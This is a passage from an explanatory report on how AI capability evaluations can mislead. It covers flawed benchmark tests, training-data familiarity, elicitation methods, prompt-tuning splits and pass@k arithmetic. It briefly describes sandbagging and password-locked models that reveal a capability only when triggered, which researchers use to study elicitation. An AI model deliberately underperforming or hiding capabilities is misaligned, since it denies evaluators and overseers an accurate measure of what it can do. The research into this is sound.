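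- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not specify.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem, a program that draws diagrams of code ignored information about data types. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which was not named in the description, so a programmer who fixed the fault with a function of any other name would fail. In another problem, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests required fixes for three. Guessing what the tests require is a task demand because it is separate from the ability to fix the described fault.

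The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where flawed tests are likely to be more common. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible and the other tests were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so flawed tests could explain most of the remaining gap to 100%.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the software's release notes. Familiarity with a project can therefore compensate for a bad test, and the resulting score overstates how well the model would do with unfamiliar code. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it could not show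 how many passes on other problems were undeserved.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. This was the label human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the automated review put the share at 4.1%. The best models had already passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If 30% are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the code.

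The two audits and the ARC-AGI-3 comparison measured what the models did under particular conditions, not their internal predictions, so they do not provide the kind of evidence of hidden knowledge that the probe experiments do.

### How much elicitation can add

Elicitation means using prompts, examples, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The institute's own methods include giving a model a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several replies, and having several copies of a model criticise each other.

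Such an average is little help in predicting the effect on a particular test. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, worked examples helped the smallest model mainly by correcting its tendency to always answer yes, so they would do little for a model without that tendency. The Duke harness likewise greatly improved performance in one game and had no effect in another.

Evaluators usually don't know how much ability a model has. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoids this problem by training models to reveal a capability only when given a password. The researchers then try to bring out the capability without the password. Because they know the model has it, they can tell when a method fails. Fine-tuning worked best. A password is an artificial obstacle, though, and fine-tuning can teach a model something new. As with prompts that might give the answer away, researchers can check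 for this by seeing whether the same training helps a similar model that never had the capability.

Official guidance on these methods is recent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

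The international guidance says evaluators should always score models the same way but may use different prompts and settings for each model when measuring the best it can do. They should try prompts on a few exploratory items, refine them on 70–80% of the items, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guidance calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

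Splitting a small test makes the final score less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and 50 remain for the final score. If the model gets 70% of them right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±13 points. An evaluator could not conclude much from a prompt that appeared to raise the score by five points. The percentages in the guidance are a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark does not need to use most of its items for refining prompts.

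Evaluators may find it hard to decide when to stop adjusting a test. The AI Security Institute tells its researchers to fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that could help. The International Network also recommends reading the records of failed runs, which may show that the model misunderstood an instruction or refused to answer. If a model scores far below the developer's own result, the evaluator may have received a faulty or reduced version.

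These checks can find fixable problems, but they can't prove that no better method exists. The evidence is stronger if several different methods stop producing gains and a second team, working independently, can't improve on the result. Even then, the conclusion may not last. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training methods and the software around a model might improve radically after its release. When a model fails a test, the result is therefore evidence about what it can do with the evaluators' methods and budget, and a report should state both. Failure through task demands differs from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

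### Missing a capability or crediting the help

A test can miss a capability if it is too demanding, or make a model look more capable than it will be in use if it provides too much help. Which error matters more depends on the decision the test will inform. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into a network should allow good tools, careful prompts and many attempts, because real attackers may have them too. A company that wants the model to update its accounts needs to know how often it succeeds with the tools and instructions its employees will use.

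Counting attempts differently can change the answer. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

probability of success in all k attempts = p^k.

| Success on one attempt | At least one success in five | Success in all five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | more than 99.9% | 33% |
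| 95% | more than 99.9% | 77% |

The middle column helps show whether an ability exists, provided that a lucky guess is unlikely. The last column is closer to what an employer needs to know. The middle column also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. An intruder knows when a password has worked, but an accountant who receives five different totals may not know which is right. The high score overstates the model's usefulness to the accountant because nobody has a perfect way to check the totals.

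ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people in its tests had no such help. That description is right for a comparison with people, but a customer whose product includes the same tools has no reason to discount the tools' contribution.

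### A practical comparison

Suppose a railway company wants to know whether a model can read a timetable well enough to tell passengers if they will make a connection. The evaluators can use the same journeys in every test and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | What a different score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ask "Will she miss the train?" instead of "Will she catch the train?" | The model prefers yes or no, or has trouble with one of the wordings |
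| Swap the order of two possible answers | It prefers a position |
| Remove the options | It was guessing, or has trouble giving its own answer |
| Let it keep its reasoning between questions | The first version put a burden on its memory |
| Give it a program that subtracts times | Arithmetic was limiting its performance |
| Have people rescore some of the replies | The automatic scorer makes mistakes |

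The evaluators should repeat each version, because a model's replies can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. They should also test some changes together, because the toddlers in the false-belief experiments succeeded only when the researchers reduced two demands at once, and a model could behave the same way. Testing two changes requires four versions: with neither, with each alone and with both. OpenAI's increase from 13.3% to 38.3% came from two changes made together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

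Removing the answer options makes scoring harder. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of the AI Security Institute note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically, but open questions give a fuller picture. When another model grades the open answers, the International Network recommends comparing a representative sample of its grades with human judgments. The sample should include both passes and failures, since checking only failures can correct a score in only one direction. People may also disagree about what counts as a correct explanation, as the judges in the comprehension dispute did.

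If the railway company compares the model with its staff, both should receive the same instructions, timetable and number of attempts. ARC Prize gave its human testers no instructions for particular games. It told the models only that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win and how to submit a move. These conditions are similar, but the statement that people can solve 100% of the games is easy to misread. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A single model run is comparable with one person's attempt, not with the best of ten.

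The final report should give the result for every format, including those that lowered the score, and say which format is closest to the intended use. ARC Prize now labels each ARC-AGI-3 result with its harness. Readers can see that Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another, and use the score from the harness whose memory is closest to what their own system will have.
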